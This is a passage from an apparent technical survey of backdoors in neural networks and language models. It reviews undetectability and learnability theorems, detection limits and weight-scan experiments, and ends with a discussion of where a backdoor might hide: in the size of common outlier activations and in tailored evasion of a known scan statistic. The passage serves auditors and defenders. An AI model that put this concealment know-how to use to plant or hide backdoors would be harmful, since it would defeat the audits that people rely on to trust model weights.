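The same paper uses digital signatures to prove a result that applies to any model, but the result covers only auditors who can query the model without seeing its weights.

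Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a stronger kind of undetectability for deeper networks. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer is a random Gaussian matrix that reduces n inputs to m values, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they can neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two inputs beyond fixed limits.
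- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range.

The distance between honest and backdoored models is then of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. This part of the theorem needs no cryptographic assumption and holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power.

The guarantee becomes strong only when the first layer compresses its input heavily. In the paper's demonstration on clothing images, the layer reduced 784 inputs to 256 values, so √(m/n) was 0.57. Reducing this value to 0.01 would require 10,000 inputs for every output. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance at practical sizes to future work. They add that some of their experimental backdoors were too strong to be statistically undetectable, though these might still be computationally undetectable.

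Their backdoor also differs from those most audits look for. It is a secret change that the attacker can add to any input while leaving the model's output almost the same. The theorem does not cover backdoors that make a model switch to harmful behaviour when a particular phrase appears in its input.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers more familiar backdoors, in which a trigger makes a pretrained image classifier choose the attacker's class. The theorem requires the classifier to end in a fixed number of fully connected layers and to make most of its predictions by a clear margin. It also assumes that sparse PCA is hard. Under these conditions, the gap between the true positive rate and the false positive rate tends to zero for every efficient test as the layers get wider. The proof gives no rate of convergence, so it puts no numerical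 bound on the gap for a network of a particular size.

This theorem's choice of clean models matters a great deal for an anomaly-based audit. Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored classifier with copies of the original to which they have added calibrated Gaussian noise. They argue that these copies are enough because they behave like the original, so any sound detector must pass them.

An auditor's false-positive rate, however, depends on the models that people publish. If clean suppliers rarely add such noise, an auditor could flag every noisy checkpoint, including the backdoored ones, and still keep that rate low. The theorem shows that the auditor could not tell which noisy checkpoints were backdoored, but not that noisy checkpoints resemble ordinary fine-tunes.

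| Result | Models covered | Main assumptions | Tests that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer of random features | Continuous learning with errors or sparse PCA is hard | All efficient tests |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep feedforward networks with a fixed random first layer | Strong compression, bi-Lipschitz later layers, discrete inputs | All tests |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers with fully connected final layers | Sparse PCA is hard, clear prediction margins, calibrated noise | All efficient tests |

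In all of these theorems, the backdoor is hidden by random numbers whose distribution the proof specifies, not by massive activations, attention sinks or heavy-tailed weights. The theorems do not apply to an ordinary language model, because its token embeddings are trained and its final RMSNorm gives the same output for a vector and for twice that vector, which a bi-Lipschitz function cannot do. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether their attack would work with discrete inputs such as text.

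Two other results come closer to language models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, work by Kalavasis and others covers some language models, but only if the honest models also contain obfuscated circuits, which ordinary models do not. Draguns and others wrote cryptographic circuits directly into a transformer's weights. They claim that an auditor cannot elicit the hidden behaviour, which does not rule out an auditor noticing that the weights are unusual.

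### Why learnability does not settle the question

Some theorems favour the defender, but they concern different tasks. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a defender who sees one input at a time and must decide whether it is the trigger. They chose this task because there were already backdoors that a defender with only the model cannot detect.

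In their game, the attacker first chooses a clean function and a distribution of inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker must change the function's output on it while changing the output on at most a share ε of all inputs. A defender with unlimited computing power can succeed with a probability of up to

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

Here VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class of functions, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of labels. Θ means "up to a constant factor". If VC is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in 100,000, the chance of failure is on the order of 1 percent. A backdoor that affects fewer inputs is easier to catch in this game, because the model's answers on other inputs are better evidence of what the clean function would have done.

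Christiano and colleagues also proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, an efficient defender can protect it, but that the converse is false. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes large neural networks. These results assume that the trigger is random, whereas a real attacker chooses it.

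Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. The question is whether such an attacker can install a trigger rule that a defender cannot learn. The proof that this is impossible is short:

1. The attacker's training procedure turns labelled examples into a model that follows the secret rule.
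2. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure.
3. The defender's model then follows the rule about as accurately as the attacker's.

An attacker cannot use poisoned inputs to install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. The proof requires those inputs to come from the same distribution on which the backdoor will later operate.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The triggers were sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One rule depended on whether the number in a single secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models followed the rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defenders' models reconstructed it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy.

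The other rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Attackers and defenders both stayed near 50 percent, no better than guessing, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples. With only 16 numbers, this failure shows a limit of gradient-based training, and another algorithm might still be able to learn the rule.

This helps an auditor who already has examples of triggers, but an anomaly-based audit starts without any. In another experiment, Kaneko obtained examples with an existing trigger-search method, Piccolo. When triggers required one or two particular strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed. Kaneko also gave the search the attacker's target output, which an auditor may not know.

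Kaneko states that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different problem from detecting a backdoor. Khilar nevertheless presents recovering triggers from weight differences as an example of Kaneko's claim. The connection is weak, because Khilar's auditor has no labelled triggers and Kaneko's theorem doesn't predict that weights alone will reveal a trigger.

These results are consistent with the undetectability theorems because Goldwasser, Bogdanov, Choudhary and their colleagues all allow the attacker to influence the weights by means other than labels, and Kaneko's proof excludes such attackers.

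### No scan can cover every attack

The main theorem of Pichler and colleagues sets a more general limit on detection. They consider a detector that is given the distribution of clean data and the suspect model's training set, but not the attacker's method. If there are infinitely many possible training examples, every such detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and attack. The same limit applies to an auditor who has only the checkpoint.

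When the number of possible examples K is finite but very large, an error rate of at most α requires roughly

N ≥ √(β · K · ln(1/(2α)))

training examples, where β is the permitted overlap between clean and poisoned examples. For texts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, K is about 10⁹⁴. With an overlap of 0.1 percent and an error rate of 10 percent, the detector would need about 4 × 10⁴⁵ training texts.

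A second theorem shows that detection is possible when K is small. If there are only ten possible examples and a tenth of the data is poisoned, about 38,000 training examples are enough for an error rate of 1 percent at the same overlap. But this detector also has access to the training data, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that someone scanning only the weights can detect the backdoor.

The impossibility result shows that for every detector there is an attack that defeats it, but different detectors may require different attacks. The cryptographic theorems instead give one attack that defeats every efficient test. Because the impossibility result describes the worst case, Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific settings and conclude that a detector has to rely on assumptions about the attacker or the data. In an anomaly-based audit, the choice of statistic is such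 an assumption.

### What experiments show about concealment

The argument that backdoors can hide in large models rests mainly on spare capacity and on the fact that weight scans become less accurate as models grow. Reese and colleagues describe the traces in these larger models as "statistically insignificant". Lower accuracy shows that particular scans failed, but it does not establish that the distance between clean and backdoored models was small, since a different statistic might still have separated them.

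A trace can also be faint in one part of a model and clear in another. Khilar reports that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured how well the weights in each layer separated clean adapters from poisoned ones. Separation was 0.07 and 0.27 in early layers but 0.74 to 0.79 in layers 21 and 27. Khilar did recover triggers from early layers, but in models where the attacker had fine-tuned full matrices. Khilar attributes the difference to the type of training, though the two studies also used different models and statistics.

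An adversary who knew the statistic evaded Khilar's scan without weakening the backdoor, but the evasion worked only against the combined ranking. In each of the eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the ten places scanned. An auditor could inspect the top token at each place, but a clean model has top tokens too, so the auditor would need another way to decide which candidates matter.

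Less targeted attempts at concealment were less successful. When attackers avoided changing the early layers, the scan still recovered a trigger token from 12 of 14 models. When they also disguised the lack of change, it recovered one from 10 of 12. Like Khilar's other results, these come only from small models.

Some traces of a backdoor are conspicuous even when they contribute little to the behaviour. In one of Khilar's experiments, for example, the backdoor survived the restoration of every scanned weight. Khilar also cites Minder and others, who found that a statistic based on the size of differences between models reflected training artefacts and was unrelated to causal importance. An attacker therefore cannot assume that a change is invisible just because it hardly affects the output.

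### Hiding inside natural outliers

None of these theorems or experiments tests whether a backdoor can hide inside a natural outlier. Such a test would deliberately place the backdoor's trace at a massive activation, an attention sink or an extreme weight, then measure whether a scan still detects it. The nearest case is TrojAI's poisoned Llama 2 model, whose trigger stood next to a prominent chat-template label, but that experiment did not test concealment.

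To hide in an outlier activation, a backdoor would have to change it by an amount that is small relative to its variation among clean models, however large the activation itself is. Suppose an activation averages 2,500 in clean fine-tunes of one base model, with a standard deviation of 10. A backdoor that adds 40 changes it by only 1.6 percent, but that is four standard deviations and gives a total variation distance of 0.95 between the clean and backdoored distributions. If the standard deviation were 140, the same change would give a distance of 0.11.

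A rare outlier also does little to hide a backdoor. If a backdoor always produces a weight above 1.0 and 2 percent of clean models have one, flagging every such model gives a TPR of 100 percent and an FPR of 2 percent. If 90 percent of clean models have one, the FPR rises to 90 percent and the rule is almost useless. An outlier hides a backdoor only if it is common in clean models and varies among them in the same way that the backdoor would change it.

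Heavy tails can make a small shift easier to detect. A shift of one standard deviation gives a distance of 0.38 under a normal distribution and 0.55 under the scaled t distribution used earlier to illustrate false alarms. In the t distribution, rare extreme values account for much of the standard deviation while most models lie close to the centre, so the same shift moves a typical model further relative to its neighbours. An auditor who uses only the mean and standard deviation would miss this advantage.

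The measurements in earlier sections suggest that a backdoor could hide more easily in a change to an inherited outlier's size than in a change to its location. Super weights kept their coordinates after instruction tuning, so a new one elsewhere would stand out, whereas the sizes of massive activations and the strength of attention sinks sometimes changed.

Each of these comparisons uses a single pair of models, so they can't be used to estimate how much clean fine-tunes vary. A direct test would measure the same outliers in many clean fine-tunes of one base model and in backdoored fine-tunes trained with the same settings.
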